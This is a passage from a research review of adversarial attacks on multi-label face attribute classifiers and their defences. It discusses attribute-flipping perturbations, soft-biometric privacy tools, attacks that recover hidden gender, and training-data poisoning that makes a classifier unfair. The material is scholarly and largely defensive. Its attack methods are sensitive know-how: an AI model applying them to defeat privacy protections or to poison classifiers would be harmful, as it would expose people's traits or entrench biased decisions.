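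Yang and colleagues also derive upper limits on the expected loss under attack. For a neural network, the worst-case loss on the training images is at most the loss on clean images plus C · μ, where μ is the size limit on the perturbation. C depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. If each of 16 layers could double its input, C would be about 65,000, so the limit can be far above the loss any real attack causes.

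The limit for new images also rises with the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions they use. A low-rank output layer therefore lowers the limit, even though it is a strong form of sharing that makes all the labels depend on a few combinations of features. This points away from the claim that sharing is a weakness, but two classifiers with the same upper limit can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. In the experiments, training that pushed the rank down did reduce the number of flipped labels, though the strongest setting also made the classifiers much less accurate.

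Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers that predict all the labels together. Their search requires only the scores and gradients, so it would also work on 40 separate networks treated as one system. Researchers could therefore use it to compare the two designs on faces.

### A matched experiment on faces

A fair test would train both designs with the Euclidean loss and with a probability loss, including the combination that Rozsa and colleagues left out. Everything else should be the same, including the layers, the training images, the starting weights for the shared layers and the stopping rule. Each design also needs several training runs. MOON is a single trained network, so any peculiarity of its shared layers affects all 40 flip rates.

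Training 40 separate networks many times would take a lot of computation, but eight attributes would be enough for a first test. Two losses and five runs would require 80 separate networks and ten multi-label ones, each of the latter still trained on all 40 attributes. The eight should include a linked pair, such as Goatee and No Beard, and attributes that were hard to flip with FFA on the separate networks, such as Wavy Hair and Wearing Necklace. Testing partly shared networks, like those of Zhang and colleagues, could show whether any effect grows steadily as more of the network is shared.

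The experimenter should attack both designs on the same test faces and report separate results for decisions that both got right and decisions that both got wrong. For each decision, the experimenter would run several strong attacks that pass the standard checks for misleading robustness, try the perturbations computed on the other design, and keep the smallest perturbation that works. The experimenter should report the smallest perturbations under the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and PASS, because the ranking of the two designs may depend on the measure.

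Each of the four goals needs its own result on the eight attributes. For a selective flip on separate networks, the attacker must run the image through all eight networks and combine their gradients, so that both designs face the same conditions. If one chosen attribute flips with smaller perturbations on the multi-label networks, in most training runs and under both losses, the claim is right for that goal. If the perturbations are similar in size but more of the other answers change, sharing has made the attack less selective without making the chosen attribute easier to flip. If Wavy Hair flips easily on the separate networks under stronger attacks, part of MOON's lead in the original comparison came from the weakness of FFA.

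## Flipping an attribute compared with hiding it

A driving licence carries a photograph so that an official or a program can check who the holder is, but a classifier can also use it to estimate the holder's age, gender and ethnicity. *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) calls this use of recognition data function creep. Traits that describe a person without identifying them are called soft biometrics, and soft-biometric privacy means preventing machines from reading these traits while the face still matches its owner. Chhabra and colleagues, who wanted to stop advertisers and others from profiling people, cite a 2017 study that reported predicting sexual orientation from a single photograph with 81% accuracy for men and 74% for women.

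An attack that flips Male makes the classifier's answer wrong, but it can provide this privacy only against people who don't know that the answer is wrong. Anyone who does know can infer the right answer, because a yes-or-no attribute has only two values.

### Keeping the face matchable

A face matcher turns each photograph into a descriptor, which is a list of numbers, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their descriptors are close enough. The outcome depends on both photographs, and someone protecting one of them doesn't know which others a matcher will compare it with. Chhabra and colleagues therefore try to keep the descriptor itself where it was. To the penalties they use for suppressing and preserving attributes, they add the term

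D(R(x), R(x′))

where R(x) is the descriptor of the original image, R(x′) that of the perturbed image, and D the ordinary distance between them.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the identity term while flipping only gender, and computed the descriptors with a face recognition network called OpenFace. In the first test, they used MUCT, a dataset of 276 people photographed with five webcams, and looked up each original and each perturbed photograph in a gallery of unperturbed ones. In the second, they took 6,000 pairs of photographs from the LFWcrop dataset, perturbed one photograph in each pair, and checked whether a matcher still judged the pairs correctly. Both OpenFace and VGGFace, a network that the identity term did not use, performed almost as well on the perturbed photographs as on the originals. They show this with curves and give no match rates.

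The VGGFace result is more useful because the protected person usually won't know which matcher a system runs. It is also a fairly demanding test, because the attacked gender classifier was a retrained VGGFace. The perturbation reversed the gender predictions of one VGGFace network while leaving the matches of another largely intact.

### What an inverted answer reveals

On MUCT, the attack on gender succeeded completely:

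| | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,741 male, 87 female | 0 male, 1,828 female |
| Women | 252 male, 1,626 female | 1,878 male, 0 female |

The classifier predicted gender correctly for 3,367 of the 3,706 images (90.9%) before the attack and for none afterwards. An observer who knows about the attack can reverse every prediction and be right on all 3,706, so the attack makes gender easier for that observer to determine.

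Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the classifier's answer reduces uncertainty about the person's gender. It is 0 bits if the answer gives no information about gender, and 1 bit if the answer fully determines gender in a set split evenly between two genders. By the counts in the table, it was about 0.57 bits before the attack and 1 bit after it.

The rise from 90.9% to 100% depends on knowing each person's true gender. The attack skipped the 339 images that the classifier already had wrong and flipped the rest, so every answer ended up wrong. A program that reversed all the answers without consulting the true labels would have corrected those 339, leaving the observer's accuracy at 90.9%.

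An attack that flips an attribute less often can hide it better. Chhabra and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier method by Vahid Mirjalili and Arun Ross, which blends the photograph with another face. The earlier method left 842 of the classifier's 3,600 answers correct, or about 23%. An observer who reversed every answer would therefore be right on 77% of the images, compared with 100% if the attack had flipped them all.

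The observer needs to know which answers to invert. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a collection carry the perturbation and nobody can tell which. Accepting the classifier's answers would still give about 82% accuracy over the whole collection, so the observer has no reason to invert them, and every protected person gets the wrong label. If 45% of the photographs carried it, the answers would be right half the time and inverting them all would not help. Above 45%, inverting them all would be more accurate than accepting them. Flipping therefore protects people best when few others use it and the perturbed photographs don't stand out.

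Attributes with more than two values are harder to invert. If a classifier places a protected face in the 20–40 age bracket, the observer learns only that this bracket is probably wrong. But the method must vary its wrong answers, because an observer could reverse a consistent change, such as always moving people up by one bracket.

### Making the answer uninformative

A classifier's output hides gender only if it has the same distribution for men and women. A probability of 0.5 for every face would meet this condition. FFA moves each face's probability close to 0.5 but stops only after crossing that threshold. Every correctly classified man therefore ends up slightly on the female side and every correctly classified woman slightly on the male side, so the sign of the score still separates them. A score so near the threshold could also reveal that someone altered the picture.

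Another option is to flip at random. If a program tosses a secret coin for each photograph and reverses the classifier's decision only on heads, the decision is right half the time, and knowing the method doesn't help the observer. This fails if the scores reveal which faces were flipped, as they would if all the flipped faces ended up close to the threshold.

Even then, the protection works against only one classifier. The shape of the jaw and the hair are still in the picture, and another classifier may read them correctly. *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy With Mutual Information Based Image* (2024) describes an attack that reduces the mutual information between a face recognition network's features and gender, rather than trying to flip an answer. It estimates the mutual information, then takes one FGS step to lower it. The attack needs gender labels but no access to a gender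 classifier. *PASS* (2025), a method unrelated to the similarity score of the same name, replaces private data with randomly chosen substitutes. The paper questions the approach of most leading methods, which train against one adversarial classifier.

### Semi-adversarial networks

The protected person can't know which gender classifier someone will run on the photograph, so the protection has to transfer to classifiers other than the one attacked. Chhabra and colleagues tested the protection of gender only on the classifier they attacked.

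*Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to make the changes instead of computing a new perturbation for each face. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then redraws it. It receives a greyscale face and a prototype, the average of all the male or all the female faces in the training data. It redraws the face in three versions, one each with the prototype of the person's own gender, a neutral mixture, and the prototype of the opposite gender.

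During training, two fixed networks evaluate the results. A gender classifier should classify the own-gender version correctly and the opposite-gender version incorrectly. A face matcher should give the own-gender version nearly the same descriptor as the original. Without the pairing of one correct and one incorrect classification, the changes overfitted to that particular gender classifier. After training, the user keeps only the autoencoder.

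Mirjalili and colleagues tested the opposite-gender version on two gender classifiers and a matcher not used in training. One classifier was IntraFace, a research program. The other classifier and the matcher were commercial. The last column gives the share of true matches that the matcher accepts when it also accepts 1% of pairs of different people.

| Dataset | IntraFace gender errors | Commercial gender errors | True matches accepted |
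|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.7% → 39.3% | 2.2% → 13.6% | not reported |
| MUCT | 8.0% → 39.2% | 5.1% → 25.4% | 99.88% → 98.44% |
| LFW | 33.4% → 72.5% | 2.8% → 18.8% | 90.29% → 83.45% |
| AR-face | 16.9% → 53.8% | 9.3% → 26.9% | 94.97% → 90.81% |

If men and women are equally common, the ideal error rate for privacy is 50%. IntraFace comes close to this on AR-face. On LFW, an observer who swapped IntraFace's answers would be right on 72.5% of the perturbed images, while IntraFace itself was right on 66.6% of the originals. Accuracy means less on LFW, where about three-quarters of the people are men. The commercial classifier was still right on 73% to 86% of the images, so the changes transferred to it only weakly.

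Matching also worsened more than the claim that it is "not substantially affected" suggests. On LFW, the matcher rejected 16.6% of true matches after the change, up from 9.7%. The training may be partly responsible, because the matching term applied only to the own-gender version, not to the opposite-gender version, which protects people.

An older method, which morphs the face with one of the opposite gender, gave the commercial classifier error rates of 41% to 54%, close to chance, but the morphed faces no longer reliably matched their owners. According to a Computer Vision News (2024) article on Peter Rot's doctoral work, this trade-off arises because gender cues are spread across many parts of the face. Hiding gender therefore means changing many regions, and each change removes some of the information that identifies the person.

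Two follow-up papers try to improve transfer by combining several semi-adversarial networks. *Gender Privacy* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2018) produces a varied set of altered faces so that at least one will fool any given classifier. But the user can't test the faces on an unknown classifier, and so can't tell which one to publish. *FlowSAN* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2019) combines the networks so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

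### PrivacyNet

*PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) extended the idea to gender, race and age, and let the user choose which of them to hide. The method has a target set and a keep set, as in a selective flip, but defines success by the performance of classifiers not used in training. A protected photograph must also match both ordinary and other protected photographs of the same person.

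The generator receives a colour photograph and the labels that the altered version should have. Its training loss has four parts:

- A discriminator, a network that tries to tell altered photographs from real ones, should take the result for a real one.
- An attribute classifier should assign the requested labels.
- A face matcher should give the result nearly the same descriptor as the original.
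- When the generator receives the result together with the original labels, it should restore the original photograph.

Mirjalili and colleagues trained the generator on CelebA and MORPH, a second face dataset, and evaluated it on test images from both and on three other datasets. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the classifier misclassifies men and women at the same rate. At 50%, the scores don't help distinguish men from women. Above 50%, the scores tend to indicate the wrong gender, so an observer can invert them.

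When the user chose to hide gender, a commercial classifier's equal error rate rose to between 20% and 40%, depending on the dataset and on which other attributes were hidden. For the research classifiers IntraFace and AFFACT, it exceeded 60%. The commercial classifier therefore still classified gender correctly at least 60% of the time, and reversing the gender labels from the other two would also give the correct answer more than 60% of the time. When the user did not hide gender, all three classified it about as well as before.

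Race was harder to hide. Mirjalili and colleagues included only two groups, people of African descent and people they label Caucasian. The commercial classifier's equal error rate rose from about 1% on the original photographs to about 20% on two datasets and 10% on two others. They divided age into three groups. When the user asked for the oldest group, the average age error was about 15 years on four datasets and 20 on the fifth, compared with about 5 years when the user left age alone. Asking for the middle group had hardly any effect.

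Three face matchers that were not used in training performed nearly as well on the protected photographs as on the originals. When the same generator was trained without a matcher, it changed gender predictions more but made matching much worse, so the training term that preserves identity limits how well the generator can hide gender.

The requirement to restore the original may be a weakness, because it trains the generator to make changes that it can undo. An observer with a copy of the generator could run a protected photograph through it once with the label "male" and once with "female", and look for signs of which result is the original. Mirjalili and colleagues don't test this, but they acknowledge that some photographs contain visible artefacts, which might let a person pick out the altered ones.

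### Commercial services

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible-Face*, tested protections on four Chinese face-analysis services (Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++). Their own method finds a small rectangle of the face from which classifiers can still predict the attributes, then uses a generator to perturb only that area. To improve transfer, training uses gradients averaged over several attributes and corrected for how much they vary between slightly different copies of the image. Protecting one photograph takes about 1.5 seconds on a graphics card.

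They first compared how well perturbations from different methods transfer among six standard image classifiers. They count a photograph as protected only if the classifier is wrong about all the chosen attributes. The success rate of their method fell by 17.2% on average when they tested it on a classifier other than the one used to compute the perturbation. For the other methods, it fell by at least half.

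The test on the commercial services used about 6,000 photographs and covered gender, age and facial expression. FGS and the method of Chhabra and colleagues did much worse than Yang and colleagues' method, while PrivacyNet did well. A method that redraws the face with a generative model had the highest success rate, but it considerably altered the person's appearance. Yang and colleagues describe their own success rate as moderate. They report a combined score for protection and natural appearance of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the service. The score's formula implies that their success rate was at least 42% on the service with the lowest score and 49% on the one with the highest.

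These comparisons have two limitations. Yang and colleagues had to reimplement the methods of Chhabra and Mirjalili from the published descriptions, so the original programs might have performed differently. They also count every answer that differs from the true label as a success, which includes mistakes that a service would have made on the unaltered photograph and makes a reliably inverted gender look like perfect protection. On attribute inversion, they point out that some of their tests involve attributes with more than two values, such as age and race, which is a good reply for those attributes but not for gender.

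They also tested eight recent tools for hiding a person's identity, which concealed the attributes in fewer than 3% of cases. A photograph that no longer matches the person in it can therefore still reveal that person's gender, age and race.

None of the six classifiers and four services was a vision-language model, a system that answers written questions about a picture. Anyone can ask such a model about a person's gender or age without using an attribute classifier. No published work appears to have tested these protections against vision-language models, so the results on commercial services may not carry over to them.

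### Recovering the hidden attribute

Terhörst and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They criticise most earlier work on soft-biometric privacy, including that of Chhabra and Mirjalili, for assuming an attacker with limited knowledge. Their evaluation has four steps:

1. Divide the photographs so that no person appears in more than one group.
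2. Apply the protection to all of them.
3. Train new attribute classifiers on some of the protected photographs, with the true labels.
4. Test these classifiers on the remaining protected photographs and report the most successful one.

Such a classifier would learn the inversion by itself. If the original network always classifies protected men as female, the new one can learn to label that pattern "male". Terhörst and colleagues measure protection by the suppression rate, the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. On MUCT, the method of Chhabra and colleagues has a perfect suppression rate of 1 against the original classifier, but a rate of −0.10 against an observer who inverts the answers, which means that the observer's accuracy is higher than the original accuracy without protection.

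An attacker can also try to remove the perturbation. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) attacked several protections on three face datasets and recovered a considerable amount of the hidden information from every protection, although some were much more resistant than others. Their techniques include filling in parts of the image (inpainting), rebuilding the whole face with an autoencoder, and removing the background. Each can destroy a finely tuned pattern of pixels while leaving the visible signs of gender in place.

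Recovery also provides a way to find the protected photographs, which the inversion argument requires. Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) use recovery this way in *Detecting Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*. If a classifier labels a photograph "female" before an attempt to undo any protection and "male" afterwards, someone has probably altered the photograph, and the observer knows to trust the second label.

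Yang and colleagues designed their method to resist such cleaning by training their generator together with a network that tries to remove the perturbation. They then gave the attacker pairs of protected and unprotected photographs to train three denoising programs, which reduced the success rate by only about 10%. Of the techniques from PrivacyProber, rebuilding the face left the success rate at 83.9% and inpainting reduced it to 69.7%. In all these tests, the attacker repairs the picture and then runs an attribute classifier on it. An attacker who trained the classifier directly on protected photographs, as Terhörst and colleagues recommend, would not need to repair them.

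*Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (Rot, Križaj and colleagues, 2024) addresses these weaknesses by generating realistic faces in which gender is obscured, so people should also find it hard to judge. This removes the mismatch that recovery attacks exploit between what people see and the classifier's output, but it suits identity checks better than holiday pictures. In a study by Yang and colleagues, most of the 30 volunteers considered face-editing methods unsuitable for photographs they would share on social media.

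### Protecting templates

Face recognition systems usually store descriptors called templates rather than photographs, so a database operator can try to remove gender from the templates without changing the photographs. *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (2020) compares templates through complementary information, roughly what a face is not like, and needs no labels for gender, age or race. A later method by Rot, described in Computer Vision News, has a separate module for each attribute, so one person can hide ethnicity and another gender, and the system can still compare their templates. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, combine this kind of privacy with templates that an operator can revoke and replace.

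Mirjalili and colleagues prefer to alter photographs because people can't interpret templates and future recognition software may not be able to read them. Template protection also does nothing for a photograph that is already online.

It also doesn't stop an observer who can use the matcher. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and Drozdowski, 2021) uses the fact that faces with very similar templates usually share soft-biometric attributes. The attacker has a small collection of faces with known attributes and can run the protection on them without knowing how it works. The attacker then compares an intercepted template with the collection and infers the person's gender from the most similar faces. The inferred gender was correct up to about 90% of the time.

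The attack works because a protected template must still resemble other templates of the same person, and protected photographs are vulnerable for the same reason. If a protected photograph still matches other pictures of the same person, an observer who finds an unprotected one can read the person's gender from it. A perturbation can't prevent this without also preventing the match.

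## Defences for attribute classifiers

The operator can train an attribute classifier to resist perturbations, check its outputs for signs of an attack, or do both. These defences also hinder people who perturb their own photographs for privacy, because making the Male attribute harder to flip makes it harder to hide a person's gender from the classifier.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images with their original labels. It looks for the weights θ that minimise, on average over the training images, the worst loss that a perturbation of limited size can cause:

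max J(θ, x + η, y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

On a network like MOON, the procedure is:

1. Take a batch of faces, each with its 40 labels.
2. Choose which attributes the attack should make wrong.
3. Compute a perturbation of size at most ε for each face, using projected gradient descent to raise the loss on those attributes.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed faces, for all 40 labels.
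5. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones may no longer fool the changed network.

With ten steps of projected gradient descent per face, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

The choice in step 2 affects which attacks the network learns to resist. If the attack raises the total loss, one perturbation targets all 40 attributes at once. With an L2 limit and 40 perpendicular gradients of equal length, it moves each score only 16% as far as an attack on that attribute alone would. The network then trains on weak attacks and may remain vulnerable to an attack on a single attribute, such as eyeglasses. Attacking one random attribute per face gives full-strength attacks, but each pass then attacks each attribute on only about 4,070 of CelebA's 162,770 training faces. Training on every combination is impossible because there are about 12 quintillion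 ways to divide 40 attributes into a target set, a keep set and a free set.

In principle, training against attacks on single attributes is enough. Every selective flip reverses at least one attribute, so a network that no permitted perturbation can fool on any attribute resists all selective flips. Training never achieves this in practice, so adding combinations that attackers are likely to choose, such as Goatee with No Beard, may still help.

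In their 2020 work on attackability, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on clean data but didn't make the classifiers much more robust. Reducing the rank of the output weights had a larger effect, and combining the two methods worked best. The adversarial training result doesn't show that classifiers can become robust without losing accuracy, because training that adds little robustness may also have little effect on accuracy. Comparable figures for a 40-attribute face network are hard to find.

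On CelebA, average accuracy could hide much of the loss in performance caused by adversarial training. A network that always predicts "absent" for Bald is rarely wrong, because few of the faces are bald, and no attack can change its prediction to "present". A useful measurement of the loss would therefore include balanced accuracy. CelebA's wrong labels are another problem, because adversarial training pushes the network to predict the wrong label for the mislabelled face and every image within ε of it.

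### Penalising attackability during training

Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, turned their analysis of attackability into a training penalty. For each label j, they compute the vector

aⱼ = −∇ₓfⱼ(x) / fⱼ(x)

It points towards the label's boundary, and under the linear approximation its length is 1/dⱼ, where dⱼ is the distance to that boundary. The attackability of the image is the greatest length that the sum of these vectors can reach for any set S of labels:

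φ(x) = max over S of ‖Σⱼ aⱼ‖, summing over the labels in S

If the boundaries for two attributes are at distances of 1.0 and 0.5, the vectors have lengths 1 and 2. Their sum has length 2.24 if they are perpendicular and 2.86 if their cosine is 0.8. Training can lower φ by moving the boundaries further away or by making the directions less alike. To find the set S, a program repeatedly adds the label that lengthens the sum most, and stops when no label lengthens it.

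During training, the method replaces the division by the score with a weight that grows exponentially as the network becomes more wrong, up to a cap. It then adds the average penalty to the ordinary loss. The table shows micro F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall pooled over all labels. The attack tried to flip as many labels as possible within a size limit. "Separate penalty" is a variant that penalises each label's gradient separately and ignores alignment.

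| Data and size limit | Clean, no penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, low rank | Attacked, separate penalty | Attacked, joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking apps, 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Everyday photographs, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Everyday photographs, 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Satellite images, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
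| Satellite images, 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The joint penalty did best in every row, but both image classifiers still failed badly at a limit of 1. At the smaller limits, the separate penalty gave about half the joint penalty's gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving boundaries away, and the rest from reduced alignment.

Strengthening the penalty on the stalking-app classifier raised micro F1 under attack from 0.34 to 0.53 and lowered it on clean data from 0.76 to 0.70. Macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, fell much further on clean data, from 0.66 to 0.46, so the rarer labels probably lost the most. The average absolute cosine between labels fell from 0.23 to 0.12, or from 0.18 to 0.06 after excluding each label's comparison with itself, which is always 1.

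Reducing alignment can make selective flips easier. In the earlier lipstick example, keeping Heavy Makeup unchanged increased the perturbation's length from 1.00 to 1.12 when the cosine was 0.8, but did not increase it when the cosine was 0. An operator who is worried about selective flips should therefore care more about distance than about alignment. Yang and colleagues tested only attacks that try to flip as many labels as possible, so their gains may not carry over to selective attacks.

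### Certified defences and compression

A better attack could overturn any of these results. A certified defence comes with a proof that its guarantee holds for any perturbation within a stated limit. *MultiGuard* (2022) is a certified defence for multi-label classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers adversarial patches, small areas of the image that the attacker can change freely. The attacks on MOON make faint changes across the whole face, so a guarantee against patches wouldn't cover them.

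Image compression is a simpler defence, but it has no proof of robustness. Song and colleagues noticed that saving perturbed images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, partly undid their multi-label attacks. This is weak evidence of robustness, because although the rounding in JPEG compression can mask gradients, an attacker who knows about it can use a smooth approximation when computing the perturbation.

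### Checking for contradictory answers

A multi-label classifier offers a check that a single-attribute classifier can't: its answers can contradict each other. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, used logical rules both to train networks and to reject suspicious images. Their method turns each rule into a penalty. For the rule that a goatee excludes No Beard, the penalty would be

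P(Goatee) · P(No Beard)

If a clean-shaven man's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.09. If an attack raises the first to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty rises to 0.81. The program adds up the penalties for all the rules and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on animals with 33 labels, on CIFAR-100 with 120, and on PASCAL-Part, whose 64 labels cover objects and their parts. The table shows how training with the rules affected results on clean test images when they also retrained the last convolutional layer.

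| Dataset | F1 without rules | F1 with rules | Rule penalty without rules | Rule penalty with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 98.6% | 99.2% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.3% | 64.0% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| PASCAL-Part | 69.1% | 71.0% | 2.45 | 0.84 |

Only 30% of the training images had labels, and the rules helped make up for the missing ones. CelebA labels every image for all 40 attributes, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller on faces.

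Melacci and colleagues then tested the networks against an attacker who didn't know the rules and computed the perturbations on a substitute network. Rejecting contradictory answers clearly improved the results, and using more rules improved them further. They counted every rejected adversarial image as a correct answer, which suits an operator who can send such images to a person but not one who needs an answer at once.

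The check's threshold was set so that it also rejected about 10% of the clean validation images. At that rate, if one photograph in 1,000 were perturbed and the check caught every one, only about 1% of the rejected photographs would be attacks. The check would do even worse on some face networks, because their predictions often contradict each other without any attack.

#### Linked attributes that flip together

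The check fails when an attack changes linked labels together. On CIFAR-100, attacks that made the network assign an image to a wrong class often also activated the matching broader class. Training with the rules can make this more likely, since it teaches the network to keep linked labels consistent. On PASCAL-Part, the check worked better on networks trained without the rules, although Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts.

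MOON has the same weakness. Most of the perturbations for Goatee also flipped No Beard, so they would pass a check on that pair even if the attacker hadn't tried to keep the two attributes consistent. This was much rarer on the separate networks, so the same check would find more contradictions there. Sharing a network may therefore make attacks harder to detect.

### Attackers who respect the rules

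A consistency check works best against attacks whose target labels contradict each other, such as making the classifier predict Goatee for a clean-shaven man while still predicting No Beard. A complete check rejects that result regardless of the size of the perturbation. The most selective attacks try to keep every linked attribute unchanged, so the check is most likely to catch them.

An attacker who doesn't need to keep the linked attributes fixed can flip them too, so the consistency check only forces a larger perturbation. Suppose a face is 1.0 from the Goatee boundary, 0.5 from the No Beard boundary and, if it is a woman's, 2.0 from the Male boundary, with all directions perpendicular. Flipping Goatee alone takes a perturbation of length 1.00. Flipping No Beard as well, to pass the check, takes 1.12 on a man's face. If the rules forbid beards on anyone who is not Male, the attacker must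 also flip Male on a woman's face, and flipping all three takes 2.29. The increase is smaller or zero if the directions align, as they do for many linked attributes on MOON.

Melacci and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the network and the rules. This attack adds the total rule penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity it minimises, which favours wrong answers that satisfy the rules. It did far more damage than the first attack, and the check helped much less. With a large enough perturbation, the attack always avoids rejection. On the animals, networks trained with the rules still needed larger perturbations than those trained without them for the same loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 this held only for small perturbations. The stronger attacker also had the network's weights, so the gap between the two attacks doesn't measure only the value of keeping the rules secret.

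Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know the rules relating attributes to each other, but this is doubtful for faces. Anyone can work out that a goatee excludes No Beard, and CelebA's labels are public.

*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) adds linked labels to the target set, as the earlier attack based on a knowledge graph does. It uses a hierarchy of word meanings, so an attack that removes "vehicle" must also remove any "car" or "truck" label. The attack then tries to leave all other labels unchanged.

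If g is the gradient of the total loss on the labels to keep, the attack multiplies its own direction by

P = I − ggᵀ / ‖g‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the direction that would change the total. One kept label can still get worse if another improves, so the attack protects kept labels less strictly than one that freezes every score. Mahmood and Elhamifar report that their attacks were both successful and consistent on three collections of everyday images. Such a hierarchy wouldn't supply the rule about goatees, so an attacker on faces would have to write such rules by hand or estimate them from the labels.

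#### Attributes without strong links

Many attacks need no such preparation, because flipping Eyeglasses or Smiling still leaves an ordinary combination of predicted attributes. If an attribute is independent of the others, the check can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a right one, however well it models which attributes occur together.

Removing an attribute is harder to detect than adding one. Melacci and colleagues note that an if-then rule holds automatically when its "if" part is false. A rule about what a goatee implies is therefore satisfied once the attacker has removed the goatee. Rules that require at least one of several attributes to be present can catch some removals, but they may miss a removed goatee if the man is still classified as having another kind of beard.

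A learned model could add statistical rules, such as "people wearing lipstick have no beard", which is almost always true in CelebA. These rules would catch more attacks, but if applied strictly, they would also reject every photograph of a bearded person in lipstick. False alarms would affect people whose appearance is unusual in the training data.

### Robustness across demographic groups

A rule that seems logical can still treat groups differently. A rule against beards on faces not classified as Male rejects images of bearded women, as well as images of bearded men whom the network misclassifies as women. It also protects women better than men against an attack that adds a goatee.

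Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, studied how an attacker can make a classifier unfair by poisoning its training data, whereas FGS and FFA perturb the photograph given to a trained network. The attacker picks a group, such as smiling men, and perturbs their pictures to make the network's internal features resemble those of another group, such as women. A second term in the attack's objective keeps the prediction for Smiling correct. The pictures keep their correct labels and look normal to people, but retraining on them shifts the decision boundary for the whole group.

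In the first experiment, 5% of the training data was poisoned. On a small network called LightCNN, the gap between men and women in the share labelled Attractive rose from 0.9 to 50.8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy fell from 77.3% to 68.0%.

The defence, robust-fair training, resembles adversarial training. It perturbs each training image to make the classifier as unfair as possible, then trains the classifier on the perturbed images. It averages the loss within each demographic group before averaging over the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. To test it, Zeng and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images. The table gives the gap between men and women on LightCNN, in percentage points.

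| Attribute and dataset | Before the attack | After the attack | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, CelebA | 0.9 | 45.1 | 18.2 |
| Smiling, CelebA | 1.8 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Age, CelebA | 2.9 | 31.3 | 12.8 |
| Age, FairFace | 6.5 | 32.8 | 14.3 |

The defence removed more than half of the fairness gap that the attack added in every row, but never restored the original fairness. It also improved balanced accuracy in every row except FairFace, where balanced accuracy fell from 72.5% after the attack to 66.5% with the defence. The poisoning method was not designed to defeat robust-fair training, so an attacker who plans for this defence might do better.

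These experiments don't show whether attacks on a trained network work equally well on men and women, and there appears to be no published measurement of this for facial attributes. Equal accuracy wouldn't imply equal robustness. A network could classify Smiling correctly for 90% of both groups, but if women's scores lay half as far from the boundary, flipping them would take perturbations half as large. For Mustache, adding the attribute may take a larger perturbation on a woman than on a clean-shaven man, because the attention maps of Serianni and colleagues suggest that classifiers rule out a moustache on women mainly by recognising them as women.

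A test for differences in robustness between groups would compare the smallest perturbations that flip correct decisions in each group. It should separate "present" from "absent" decisions, because almost all the correct Mustache decisions on women are "absent", and a difference between the two kinds of decision could be mistaken for a difference between groups. CelebA has labels for Male and Young but none for race, so a comparison by race would need another dataset, such as FairFace.
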